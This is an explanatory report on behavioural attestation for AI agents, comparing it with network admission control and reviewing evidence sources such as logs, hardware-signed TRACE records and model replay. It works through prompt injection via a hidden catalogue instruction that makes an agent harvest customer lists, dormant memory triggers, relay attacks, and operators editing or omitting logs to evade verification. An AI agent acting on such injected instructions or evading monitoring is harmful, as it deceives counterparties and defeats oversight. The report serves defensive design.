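# Behavioural attestation of AI agents before they are allowed to connect

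## What behavioural attestation is and what it adds to identity checks

Behavioural attestation is a proposed security check for AI agents, which are programs built on language models that plan their own steps and use tools such as search, databases and payment systems. Before an agent connects to another agent or to a service, it presents a signed statement that its recent conduct matches a profile the other side trusts. The other side can verify the statement, and then decides whether to accept the connection and how much access to give. The proposals are recent, and most concern agents that work across company boundaries, where the two sides may have no history with each other.

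Suppose a manufacturer needs a new source of pump housings. Its purchasing agent finds a supplier and asks to connect to the supplier's sales agent. The two agents have never dealt with each other. The sales agent can quote prices, show stock levels and take binding orders, so the supplier could suffer a loss if the purchasing agent is not what it seems. The purchasing agent is the requesting agent, and the supplier's sales agent is the admitting party. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents*, the web page of a new research centre, describes a similar pair, but its example is about whether one company's claims about its production, emissions and finances are true, while behavioural attestation is about how the agent behaves.

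### Four questions about a stranger

The supplier may want to know who the agent is, what it may do, what software it is running, and how it has behaved. These questions are answered with different techniques, and a good answer to one gives the supplier little information about the others.

Identity checks rely on cryptographic keys. The purchasing agent signs its request with a private key and shows a certificate in which the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) lets each organisation run its own certificate authority, so two companies can recognise each other's agents without a common authority. Some designs deliberately cover only identity. AgentLair (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes the draft of a naming service for agents whose registry covers only the question "Who are you?" and leaves behavioural reputation to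 other layers.

Permission is a separate matter. The manufacturer might authorise its agent to request quotes and place orders of up to €50,000. It could then write those limits into a signed token for the supplier to read.

To answer the software question, the supplier needs a measurement of what is running, usually a hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes. Messous (2026) drafts a token format for AI agents and describes a company's agent that proves its model hash and data retention policy before it reaches a protected interface. Messous leaves "behavioral manifests" for the future. Nguyen and Husain compare the running model, a tool's code and a hash of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) with approved versions.

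An agent can pass all of these checks and still misbehave. In *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, Pelto (2026) therefore adds the question "Is this agent currently acting like itself?" Pelto argues that most authorisation schemes use a credential to establish trust at login and maintain that trust until someone revokes it, even though the agent's behaviour can change in the meantime without affecting the credential.

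Prompt injection is the clearest case. An outsider plants text in something the agent will read, and the agent follows it as though its operator had written it. Suppose the purchasing agent opened a parts catalogue yesterday, and a hidden line in the catalogue, now in the agent's memory, told it to collect customer lists from every supplier it meets. Today it presents a valid certificate, a valid spending limit and an unchanged model, toolset and system prompt, because the catalogue altered none of them. Only its actions look different. It used to ask about prices, but since yesterday it has made eleven requests for customer data. Nguyen and Husain state that their software check does not defend against instructions hidden in the data a request carries. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) also points out that an injection can change an agent's behaviour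 after an authorisation check has succeeded.

The software check may be enough to catch a changed model. If someone swaps the model behind the purchasing agent for a cheaper or doctored one, the key and certificate stay the same, so the identity check still passes. Nguyen and Husain tested this in a simulation with two organisations, five agent models and 14 attack scenarios. Their system stopped none of the model swaps without the software check and all of them with it. For edited system prompts, the share of attacks stopped rose from 27% to 100%, and in the original 27% the model itself had refused to go along. However, the simulation made simple comparisons inside a single program, with no signed report from a remote machine. It shows that the comparison works when the measurement is trustworthy, but the supplier's difficulty is getting a trustworthy measurement from somebody else's computer.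 A manufacturer that rents its model from a third party may not even be able to hash it.

Behaviour could then serve as a fallback. Pelto expects a swapped model to show up as drift, a change from the agent's trusted profile, within "a bounded number of measurement windows". The draft doesn't specify that number, and Pelto concedes that the protocol can mitigate this attack but not eliminate it.

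A thief who copies the manufacturer's private key can run a different agent, and every signature that agent makes will verify. Nguyen and Husain argue, without having measured it, that a certificate is useless to someone who lacks its key, but that protection fails once the key is stolen. A software check exposes the thief only if the proof depends on something the thief could not copy, such as a particular chip. The thief also inherits the genuine agent's good record, so a supplier who checks that record an hour after the theft will find nothing wrong. The behavioural check starts to help when the thief's own actions enter the record, which is one reason to demand freshness, meaning assurance that the evidence is recent and not a replay of an old statement.

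### Who does what

Engineers already have a vocabulary for such checks. In remote attestation, one system gives another believable information about its own state. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out the parties involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's protocol documents, issued it in 2023 as RFC 9334. It is formally an informational document with IETF consensus, though people often call it a standard, and it leaves message formats to other specifications.

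| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The manufacturer's purchasing agent, together with the software that records its actions |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and vouches for the result | An auditing service that the supplier trusts |
| Relying party | Uses the result to make its own decision | The supplier's sales agent |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can collect and sign evidence properly | The maker of the recording software, or of the chip beneath it |
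| Reference value provider | Supplies the values with which the verifier compares the evidence | Whoever writes the trusted profile, for instance the agent's vendor |

One entity can fill several roles. The supplier could run its own verifier, and the agent's vendor could be both the endorser and the profile writer.

Birkholz and colleagues wrote mainly with devices in mind, and one of their use cases is a network that gives full access only to machines in good security health. Their definitions also fit agents fairly well. Evidence may include "configuration data, measurements, telemetry, or inferences", which leaves room for a log of actions. Sokolov (2026), in *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures*, treats a signed record of an agent's action, the authority for it and its outcome as evidence in the RFC's sense, to be tied to hardware-backed evidence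 about the machine. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) likewise uses the action record for authorisation and outcome, and the hardware evidence for the state of the platform.

Reference values can also be extended to behaviour. In older systems they are "known-good" hashes, and the verifier checks for an exact match. Birkholz and colleagues allow any sort of comparison, which behaviour requires because a week of purchasing can be close to a profile or far from it but will never match it exactly.

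Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into a target environment, which is examined, and an attesting environment, which collects the claims. They require that the target be unable to give the attesting environment false information. This rules out the easiest design for the purchasing agent, in which the language model reports on its own behaviour. Pelto allows self-made attestations but gives them a base weight of 0.3, compared with 1.0 for those from independent measuring services, and excludes them from any network-wide score.

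The verifier appraises the evidence under its own policy and reports, say, that the last seven days fit the profile. The supplier then applies its own policy to that report to decide whether to accept the caller. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice one makes about it. Given the same report, a supplier of pump housings might accept a caller that a supplier of missile parts would refuse.

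### From past conduct to the next session

A software attestation is a claim about the present state of a machine, but the supplier in the example wants to know whether the purchasing agent will behave acceptably once the connection is open. Behavioural attestation relies on the inference that, because the agent has behaved well recently, it will behave acceptably in the next session.

A formula makes it easier to see what this takes for granted. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *Fortifying the Agentic Web*, who list "Behavioral Attestation" among the parts of their security architecture, compute the behavioural component of an agent's trust score as

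$$B_i(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \text{similarity}(\text{action}_j,\ \text{expected}_j)$$

Here $i$ is the agent, $t$ the current step and $w$ the number of recent actions reviewed. The score is the average similarity between those actions and what the verifier expected. If similarity runs from 0 to 1 and $w$ is 100, then 98 perfect matches and two complete misses give a score of 0.98. A high score is a reason to admit the agent only if three premises hold, each about a different part of the formula.

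**Attestation assumes that the evidence is true and complete.** The term $\text{action}_j$ stands for what the agent did, but the verifier has only a record of it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) warns that a hash does not make a record true, a signature does not show that anyone authorised the action, and lodging a log's fingerprint with an outsider does not show that the log captured everything. Suppose the manufacturer's recorder covers the agent's email and ordering tools but misses a second messaging channel, and the agent sent its requests for customer lists through that channel. The log would omit those requests even though every entry in it is genuine and correctly signed.

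The $\text{expected}_j$ term rests on the premise that the profile describes acceptable behaviour. Pelto acknowledges that NBTP measures deviation from an agent's own historical pattern and does not define good or bad behaviour. A purchasing agent that has harvested price lists since its first day would therefore match its profile perfectly. An innocent change can just as easily produce a large deviation, for example if the manufacturer opens a second factory and its agent suddenly asks for four hundred quotes instead of forty. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats a behavioural observation as candidate evidence only and does not assume that a single anomaly proves a failure, which seems the right default.

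**Behavioural attestation assumes the agent will go on as before.** The sum covers behaviour only up to $t$, and the session begins after that. This gap matters less for an ordinary program with fixed code, because the same input tends to produce the same result. An agent's next action depends heavily on what it reads next, and in a new session much of that comes from a party it has never dealt with. The agent may also carry something harmful from earlier sessions. Huang and colleagues describe attacks in which a command planted in an agent's long-term memory lies dormant until some event triggers it, perhaps several sessions later. Until then, the agent's record is clean and accurate. Behaviour can also change after admission for other reasons, for example because the operator planned it.

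Better signatures help with the first premise, and only with part of it. They do nothing for the other two.

### An older idea from trusted computing

Researchers wanted to attest behaviour long before language-model agents existed. In the 2000s an industry consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, specified a tamper-resistant chip for ordinary computers and defined trust as the expectation that a device "will behave in a particular manner for a specific purpose". But *Model-Driven Remote Attestation* (Gu, Ding and colleagues, 2008) criticised most methods for checking only integrity. In these methods, each layer of software hashed the next one before starting it, and a remote party compared the hashes with a list of approved ones.

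*Semantic Remote Attestation* (Haldar, Chandra and Franz, 2004) points out that an approved hash identifies the program that is running but "says nothing about program behavior". The program may still have bugs or do harm, and the remote party has to trust the vendor that it won't. The paper proposes a trusted virtual machine, a layer of software that runs the program, can analyse its code and monitor its execution, and reports on the properties the remote party asked about. It describes a prototype with two applications, a peer-to-peer protocol and a distributed computing job. *Property Attestation* (Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM, 2004) proposes certifying security properties instead of exact binaries, partly so that a machine can be trusted without disclosing its whole configuration.

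The term itself followed soon after, in *A behavior-based remote trust attestation model* (Zhang and Wang, 2006) and *Behavioral attestation for web services (BA4WS)* (2008). The second paper covers a case close to that of the manufacturer and its supplier. It provides a policy language for stating how a business partner's platform should behave before sensitive data goes to it. Gu and colleagues split the task into two checks: whether the rules a remote system enforces match what the other party expects, and whether the system follows them.

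Haldar and colleagues relied on portable code that carries its types and class structure in a form an analyser can read. A language model's weights contain nothing as easy to interpret, which is probably why the newer proposals rely on records of what an agent has done.

The proposals for agents are still mostly drafts and prototypes. Pelto's protocol is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months; its expiry date was 6 October 2026. Messous and Sokolov also wrote individual drafts, and another draft, *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, is no longer active. Nguyen and Husain released working software and measured it against attacks, but their attestation results concern an agent's configuration, not its conduct. To allow for this early stage, Pelto requires anyone who deploys NBTP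 without an empirically validated baseline to disclose this and to present the output as a measure of deviation, not as a verdict that an agent is a threat.

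## Network admission control as the precedent

Proposals for agents are recent, but since the mid-2000s companies have required computers to report their own condition before joining a network. This practice, called network admission control or network access control, keeps badly maintained machines away from the rest. Three designs set the pattern. Cisco, the network equipment maker, sold Network Admission Control (NAC). Microsoft (2004) announced Network Access Protection (NAP) as a uniform way to detect the "health state" of a computer that tries to connect and to restrict its access until it complies with policy. In 2005 the Trusted Computing Group introduced Trusted Network Connect (TNC), an open architecture for products from different vendors.

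Sangster, Khosravi and colleagues (2008) judged that these products did not work together adequately. *Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA)*, which the IETF published as RFC 5209, sets out requirements for common protocols and describes step by step what such a system does.

### How a desktop gets onto the network

In the main example of RFC 5209, an employee returns from holiday and switches on his office computer. The computer has to report its posture, meaning its security state. With the login that usually comes first, the sequence is:

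1. The desktop contacts a switch or gateway, and the employee or the machine logs in. Many networks use 802.1X for this, a standard under which the switch carries no ordinary traffic from a machine until the login succeeds.
2. A server asks for the desktop's posture. It has a separate validator for each subject in the company's policy, here operating system patches, the firewall and antivirus software.
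3. On the desktop, a small program for each subject, the posture collector, checks the local privacy rules and returns the values it may disclose.
4. Each validator compares the reported values with the expected ones. The firewall and antivirus software pass, but the operating system lacks a recent patch for a serious vulnerability.
5. The server combines the results into one decision, and the network moves the desktop to a restricted segment, with instructions for repair.
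6. The desktop installs the patch, asks again to join and goes through the whole assessment a second time. It passes and gets full access.

An administrator could also have refused the desktop, or allowed it onto the network with limited access and a warning. The overall decision doesn't have to follow every individual result. In another example from Sangster and colleagues, a student checks a shared computer in a school terminal room and learns that its antivirus software is off. The server still rates the computer compliant, because the school's policy allows this as long as the computer is patched and its firewall is running.

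The products differed mainly in where they enforced admission. In Cisco's system, a program on the computer reported the antivirus state to a Cisco router, which forwarded it to an access control server and enforced the server's decision. NAP could enforce admission through 802.1X, remote-access connections, the service that assigns network addresses, or IPsec, which protects traffic between machines. With IPsec, a computer that passed received a health certificate, according to Microsoft's *Network Policy and Access Services Overview*. This is probably the closest precedent for behavioural attestation, because the computer could present a signed statement about its condition in later connections. TNC did not prescribe where to enforce admission, and the IETF group made its own 2010 posture protocols compatible with TNC.

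### Why Microsoft withdrew NAP

Microsoft released Network Access Protection (NAP) with Windows Server 2008, deprecated it in 2013 with Windows Server 2012 R2, and later removed it from Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016. The deprecation notice, *Features Removed or Deprecated in Windows Server 2012 R2*, lists alternatives but gives no reason.

The most direct explanation comes from an outside consultant's blog post, *DirectAccess Windows 10 and Network Access Protection NAP* (Hicks, 2015), which attributes the decision to minimal adoption but gives no figures. ITPro Today's *Network Access Protection in Windows Server vNext* attributes it to newer technologies, namely DirectAccess, which connects remote computers to a company's network, and Web Application Proxy, which publishes individual applications.

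The two explanations are compatible, and Microsoft's advice on replacements suggests what the company had come to prefer. It recommends managing remote computers continuously, so that they are healthy all the time and "not only when they try to access resources in the corporate network". It also notes that NAP gives users access to the full internal network, while Web Application Proxy can limit them to the applications they need. Microsoft does not present either point as the reason for the withdrawal, but both describe weaknesses of a single check when a device connects, and a design for agents could easily have the same weaknesses.

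The withdrawal also caused trouble for customers who had made health reports compulsory. Hicks explains that DirectAccess applied the NAP requirement to all clients or to none, so once Windows 10 no longer had the software to produce a report, even well-maintained Windows 10 machines couldn't connect to these deployments. An admitting party that insists on behavioural attestation would likewise shut out every agent whose operator doesn't support the format. Some demand for entrance checks survived. In 2017 a reader told Hicks that many customers were still looking for a replacement, and Hicks could only suggest a third-party firm.

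### The lying endpoint

In the desktop example, the company learns about the missing patch from the desktop's own report. Malware that controls the desktop could make the collectors report a patched system with a running firewall, and the validators would then approve an infected machine. Sangster and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs the endpoint (the connecting device) to report its posture accurately, and they place the detection of "lying endpoints" outside its scope. They describe the system as a service that alerts cooperating machines when they are out of date.

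Four years later, *The Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA) Asokan Attack Analysis* (Salowey and Hanna, 2012, RFC 6813) described the external measurement agent, a defence that other organisations had developed. This is hardware, firmware or software that is especially hard to compromise and that observes which security-relevant software the machine has loaded. It exchanges protected messages with the validator on the server. The ordinary collector on the desktop only passes these messages along, and the validator does not need to trust it. The protection has to reveal deleted messages and cut-off sessions as well as altered text, because otherwise a compromised collector could discard messages that report a problem.

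The same defence is harder to build for an AI agent's conduct. A measurement agent can inspect a desktop's software in one place, as it loads. To report on conduct, the measuring component would have to monitor every email, order and database query while the AI agent works, and some of these may run through other companies' services.

### The relay attack

Even if the measuring component works and no machine can misreport its own state, an attacker can present a true report about a different machine. Salowey and Hanna call this the NEA Asokan attack, after Asokan, who co-wrote a 2002 paper on a similar trick with login messages. The attack involves an infected machine, the good server the attacker wants to deceive, a clean machine, and a bad server the attacker controls.

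The infected machine requests access from the good server, which requests a posture report. At the same time, the bad server gets the clean machine to undergo an assessment. The attacker passes the good server's questions to the clean machine and carries the answers back. Every answer is accurate for the clean machine, recent and properly signed, so the good server classifies the infected machine as healthy and lets it in.

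The same attack could work on the agents in the manufacturer and supplier example. A fraudster sets up a fake supplier, and the manufacturer's purchasing agent contacts it. The purchasing agent presents its attestation of good conduct, as it would to any supplier. The fraudster's agent forwards the attestation to the real supplier, which sees a valid signature on a good record and cannot tell that the record belongs to another agent.

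Demanding a fresh report doesn't help, because the attacker relays the exchange live. Authentication doesn't help if the attacker has legitimate credentials, as Sangster and colleagues noted in 2008. The remedy in both documents is to tie the report cryptographically to the connection over which it arrives. When two parties open a connection using TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, the opening exchange gives both of them data specific to that connection. The measuring component includes a value derived from these data in its protected report. The attack involves two connections, one between the clean machine and the bad server and another between the infected machine and the good server. The clean machine's report contains the value for the first connection, which doesn't match the value for the second, so the good server rejects the report.

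Salowey and Hanna also considered binding the report to the identities of the two parties. They found this useful but weaker, since it doesn't tie the report to one connection, and in 2012 there was no standard way to extract an identity from a TLS session. They also require that neither end alone control the secret underlying values derived from exported key material. Otherwise an attacker in the middle could try to make both connections produce the same value. A later section describes the message fields in which agent protocols carry such a binding.

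Even a correct binding works only if the measuring component takes the value from the agent's actual connection, a weakness that matters more for agents than for office computers. A dishonest operator might run a well-behaved agent alongside a badly behaved one and give the good agent's recorder the connection value of the bad one. The recorder would then sign a true account of the good agent's conduct but tie it to the bad agent's connection.

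### From one check to repeated checks

Engineers saw early on that a machine's health can change after admission. Sangster and colleagues list reassessment as one of the main uses of their model, triggered by a timer or by an event such as suspicious behaviour or a new policy. In one of their examples, an employee accidentally turns off the firewall on a desktop. Monitoring software detects the change and requests a new assessment from the server, which responds that the firewall must be on for the machine to stay on the network.

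Repeating the full check takes time, so the model lets the server issue a dated, signed statement of compliance after a successful assessment. The machine can reuse this statement for a limited period. A longer period saves work but increases the risk that the statement is out of date. Anyone who issues attestations to agents faces the same choice, but agents can change much faster than machines.

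Zero-trust designs extended this idea. A device gets no lasting privilege from being inside the company network or from having passed an earlier check. Each request for a resource needs its own authorisation, which may take the device's current state into account, and approval covers only that resource. In its advice on replacing NAP, Microsoft similarly favoured continuous health checks and access to single applications.

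More frequent checks shorten the time a bad state can go unnoticed, but they don't eliminate it. If a supplier rechecked the purchasing agent every ten minutes, an agent that turned bad just after one check could copy a customer list long before the next. Narrow access helps more here, because an agent that can only read prices can't copy customer records.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Admission control gives behavioural attestation a tested division of labour and a clear account of two attacks, but it measured the health of machines. NAP left the conduct of a machine's user to other controls. Microsoft's documentation states that NAP was not designed to secure a network against malicious users, and that it would not stop an authorised person with a compliant computer from uploading a malicious program. With an AI agent, the program that connects also decides what to do, and behavioural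 attestation is meant to judge those decisions. We can therefore learn little from two decades of health checks about whether measuring behaviour will work.

**A patch level is a fact, while conduct has to be estimated.** A patch is either installed or missing, so a validator can compare one reported value with one expected value. Suppose, by contrast, that the purchasing agent improperly asks for customer data in one session out of a hundred, at random and independently of earlier sessions. The chance that its last 100 sessions contain no such request is

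$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

A complete and honest record of those sessions would show no misbehaviour more than a third of the time. A longer record would help, but it would also give more weight to old behaviour, which may predate a change to the agent's model or memory.

An agent's conduct also depends on its input. The desktop's patch level stays the same when the desktop contacts a new server, but the purchasing agent could encounter its first hidden instruction in a new supplier's catalogue. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, describe agent behaviour as nondeterministic and dependent on context, and conclude that fixed policies and trust boundaries are not enough for it.

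Both devices and agents can change during a session, but the change is much easier to detect on a device. When the employee in human resources turned off the firewall, the monitoring software could check that setting directly. An injected instruction can change an agent's behaviour without changing any setting. The monitor then has to infer the problem from the agent's next few actions, and one of those may do the damage before the monitor detects it.

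**Repair has no clear counterpart for agents.** The desktop received instructions, installed a patch and passed the second assessment, perhaps within minutes. An operator can clear an agent's memory, restore its system prompt or replace its model, but none of this changes what the agent did last week. If the verifier looks at the last hundred actions and eleven of them were improper requests, the score stays low until newer actions replace those eleven. The agent may then be unable to get the new connections it needs to improve its record. An operator could discard the old record after a repair, but a dishonest operator could claim a repair to erase misconduct. A test environment might provide new evidence, if the admitting party believes that the agent acts the same way there. Rules for quarantining agents, which a later section covers, have to address this problem.

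The last difference is in who owns the computer and the network. Sangster and colleagues expected their technology to be used mainly where one company owns both. They also accepted its use on a contractor's laptop if the contractor agrees to the company's policies in return for access. But they did not expect a coffee shop to assess the same laptop, since that could invade the contractor's privacy. When two agents come from companies that have never dealt with each other, their situation is initially closer to the coffee shop case. A supplier could move it towards the contractor case by making attestation a condition of trade, but the manufacturer would have to agree to reveal something about how its agent works.

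### Two proposals that carry the idea over to agents

Wang, Raskar and colleagues (2025), in *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice*, extend zero trust from devices to agents under the name Zero Trust Agentic Access. In their account, existing zero-trust access verifies identity and can add steps such as a second login factor and a posture check. Their version also requires an agent to verify another agent's capabilities, skills, location and reputation before connecting to it.

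The information comes from a registry, the NANDA Index, which holds signed claims about each agent. Third parties, such as agent auditing services, may add certificates and reputation scores. A company can turn its policy into a query, so that its agent finds only partners with a certain certificate and without certain content flags. The supplier and the manufacturer can each look up the other's agent in the registry. Wang and colleagues illustrate the design with business scenarios but do not measure how well it works. They also do not specify how an auditing service would turn an agent's conduct into a score.

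The approach has little to offer for what Wang and colleagues call "Newly Seen Agents", which have recently joined the registry and have few verifiable facts about their skills or reputation. They consider these agents a significant risk and call for strategies to deal with them, but do not develop one. Network admission control did not have this problem because a server can check a new laptop's patch level at once, whereas a new agent has no past conduct to check.

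Tran and colleagues instead ask how a company can restrain an agent without relying on the agent's good behaviour. An agent that can fall for an injected instruction can't reliably enforce rules on itself, so they move enforcement outside it. Each agent gets a sidecar, a separate program that intercepts every tool call, file access, message and other external action. A control plane that the agents can't modify supplies the rules. The sidecar decides clear cases using fixed rules, such as a list of permitted destinations. It sends cases that depend on purpose or context to a semantic engine, which can allow, change or refuse the action, or refer it to a person for approval. By default, an agent can reach nothing. For each task, it receives narrow permissions that specify the destination, the type of data and the purpose.

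An admission check governs only the connections that pass through it. This argument goes back to Ethane, a 2007 design for company networks based on the premise that network policies work only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. If several agents with good attestations began coordinating on a message board that their operators had not approved, an admission check on their approved connections would examine none of those messages.

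Tran and colleagues offer a reference architecture for further research and do not report a test of it. They also list its limits. The semantic engine relies partly on context that the agent supplies, so an attacker who controls the agent may be able to mislead the engine. The sidecar can't see what an outside service does with data sent outside the company. Rules written in advance can't easily cover agents that start helper agents or find new tools while they work.

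The mechanism covers only what an agent sends, which is its most important limit for an admitting party. The manufacturer could use a sidecar to stop its purchasing agent from asking for customer lists, but the supplier does not control that sidecar and may not know whether it exists. Tran and colleagues consider incoming traffic much harder to filter, because the information needed for a decision has to come from the sender, who may hide or fake it. They suggest that senders could attach verifiable labels in a format both sides have agreed on beforehand. A supplier facing an unknown agent would again have to rely on a signed statement from the other side.

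## Where evidence of an agent's behaviour comes from

A signed statement from the other side is only as reliable as the records behind it. Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent took 100 actions last week, and 11 of them were improper requests for customer lists. The manufacturer gives a verifier only the records of the other 89. The verifier checks every signature, finds that all 89 actions fit the trusted profile and signs an attestation in good faith. The attestation misleads the supplier about the agent even though nobody forged anything.

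The selection problem is that whoever chooses the evidence can largely determine the result. Signatures don't help, because they protect only the records that reach the verifier. How serious the problem is depends on who watches the agent, and there are six main possibilities.

| Source of evidence | Who observes | Who signs | What can go missing | What the supplier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
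| The agent's own report | The agent | The agent | Anything | The agent itself |
| Host or runtime logs | Software around the agent | Usually the operator | Actions that bypass the logger, and entries the operator withholds | The operator |
| Records from a trusted execution environment | A program inside protected hardware | A key that the hardware protects | Actions that bypass the program, and whole records | The chip maker, the program and whoever has physical access to the machine |
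| Receipts | Earlier counterparties | Each counterparty | Receipts that the agent doesn't show | The counterparties, and their independence from the operator |
| Test probes | A tester | The tester | All conduct outside the test | The tester, and that the agent acts the same way elsewhere |
| Independent scans | A scanning service | The scanning service | Text that the agent never submits | The scanner, and the agent's choice of text |

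### Reports and logs from the operator's side

An agent's own report is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. The agent can leave anything out, and it might do so because of an instruction hidden in a parts catalogue it has read.

Logs are better evidence because separate software writes them. In the prototype by Nguyen and Husain, a monitor checks requests when they enter an organisation, just before the agent's model runs, and at every tool call, which it also logs. Adapters of under 40 lines connect the monitor to six common toolkits for building agents. But the prototype's attestation relies on reports from the calling agent's own host, and Nguyen and Husain have not built the hardware protection that would let an outsider trust that host.

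A common format would at least let a verifier read logs from different vendors. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for signed records of messages, tool calls, reasoning traces and system events. A common format doesn't help with actions that bypass the recorder, such as the requests sent through a second messaging channel in the earlier example.

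Operators can also edit their logs. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. A change to entry 40 then breaks the link to entry 41. This stops an outsider from altering the log unnoticed, but not the operator. According to *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the documentation of a gateway for agents' tool calls, anyone who holds a software signing key can rebuild a valid chain after editing the log. The manufacturer could delete its eleven bad entries, recompute the hashes and sign the shorter log.

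*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent custodian keep the records of an agent's actions. SCITT is an IETF design for public registers that accept new entries but do not allow changes to old ones. The operator issues a record of each important action, and can't quietly replace it once the custodian holds it. The operator still decides what to hand over, so the arrangement protects much better against editing records than against omitting them.

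Even a complete log of tool calls may not show that an agent misbehaved. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists what its software for governing agents does not detect, including prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, made-up content in a call to a permitted tool, and a series of permitted calls that together do harm. For example, a database query followed by a message may be routine or may be data theft, and the verifier needs the contents and order of the calls to tell which.

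### Records that hardware signs

Running the recorder in a trusted execution environment could take it out of the operator's control. According to *AI Identity* (2026), such an environment protects a program's code from being altered and its data from being read while the program runs. When the recorder starts, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the operator can't read. A verifier then compares the hash with the approved recorder's. If the manufacturer had changed the recorder to skip requests for customer lists, the hashes would differ.

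TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open format for records made in this way. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. In August the Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, announced that it would govern the format. TRACE mostly joins existing standards together. As Infosecurity Magazine explains, the roles of attester, verifier and relying party come from RFC 9334, the architecture described at the start. The project's page for *TRACE v0.1* gives an example record for a payments agent, with these main parts:

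| Part of the record | What it contains | Where the format comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | The full set of claims, under one signature | Entity Attestation Token (EAT), RFC 9711 |
| Subject | The agent's name as a running program | SPIFFE, a naming scheme for software services |
| Model | Provider, version and a hash of the weights | Inventories of AI components |
| Runtime | The type of chip and the hash of the software it measured | RATS and EAT |
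| Policy | A hash of the rules, and whether the system enforces them | TRACE |
| Tool transcript | A hash of the tool calls, and their number | MCP and A2A, protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other |
| Build provenance | Who built the software, and from what | SLSA, a supply-chain standard |
| Appraisal | The verifier's result, and the policy it applied | EAT Attestation Results (EAR) |
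| Transparency | A link to an entry in a public register | SCITT |

These parts are at different stages of development. EAT has been a Proposed Standard since 2025, but EAR was still a draft in May 2026, according to the references in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. TRACE is developing quickly, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) already cites a version 0.2. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE package in ten weeks. Automated systems account for many package downloads, so we can't infer from this figure how many agents produce TRACE records.

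The gateway mentioned above is TRACE's reference implementation. It runs inside the protected environment, where it intercepts every tool call, checks it against the policy, and allows or blocks it. The hash of the policy enters the hardware's report before any code runs. A signed TRACE record then leaves the protected environment, while the contents of the calls stay inside.

A supplier who receives such a record learns a lot about the machine but little about the agent's behaviour. In the published example, the tool transcript appears only as one hash and the number 3, so the supplier can tell that the agent made three calls but not what they were. To judge the calls, the supplier or its verifier needs the transcript itself, which it can check against the hash.

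The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, notes that the evidence also does not prove that "the policy is the right policy". A manufacturer whose rules allow its agent to collect customer lists could still obtain a valid record that the agent obeyed those rules. The enforcement setting also matters. It is "enforce" in the example record but "advisory" in the gateway's quick-start configuration, which suggests that the gateway reports violations in that mode without blocking them. A careful supplier would therefore check this setting and ask to see the policy.

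Mboizi (2026) notes in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents* that the evidence can show that a particular workload ran under the recorded conditions, but not that its decisions were correct, safe or lawful. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that knowing an agent runs on verified hardware is not enough, and calls for attestation of its capabilities as well.

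Another difficulty is that a program's hash describes it as it was when it started, while an agent's behaviour continues for days. *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes attestation at launch as well established and continuous attestation at runtime as "largely undefined".

**Physical access to the hardware is another weakness.** The Agentic AI Foundation explains that these environments are designed to resist remote attackers and rogue administrators who have no physical access to the machine. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers used a device that cost less than $1,000 to extract attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems. This is a particular problem for behavioural attestation between companies, because the party under suspicion may own the computer. A manufacturer that keeps its server in its own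 building, for example, has the physical access such an attack needs. Running the agent at a large cloud provider would help, since the provider would then hold the machine, but the supplier would need proof of where the agent runs.

### Running the model again

A verifier with a log but no special hardware can test whether the log is plausible. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a reproducibility check. A language model tends to produce nearly the same output when given the same input and settings, so the verifier can repeat a recorded step and compare the new output with the logged one.

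In Zhou's design, each agent has a certificate that names its model, contains a hash of its permitted tools and states how reproducible its output should be. A shared ledger stores cryptographic fingerprints of each interaction's inputs and outputs, along with the settings needed to replay it. The verifier obtains the recorded inputs, checks them against the fingerprints and runs the named model on them. If the new output differs from the recorded one by more than the certificate allows, the verifier flags the interaction, because the manufacturer may have swapped the model or altered the record.

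Zhou measured reproducibility for nine models from seven providers, in 15,120 comparisons, and found that it varied by a factor of 5.8 between models. The check is therefore much better at detecting substitutes for some models than for others. A model with poor reproducibility needs a generous threshold, which a substitute can also meet. Zhou also proves that one unverifiable agent in a chain prevents verification of every agent after it, and recommends highly reproducible models for the middle of a chain.

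How many replays are enough? Zhou gives a bound for an adversary that passes $n$ checks:

$$\epsilon \leq 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

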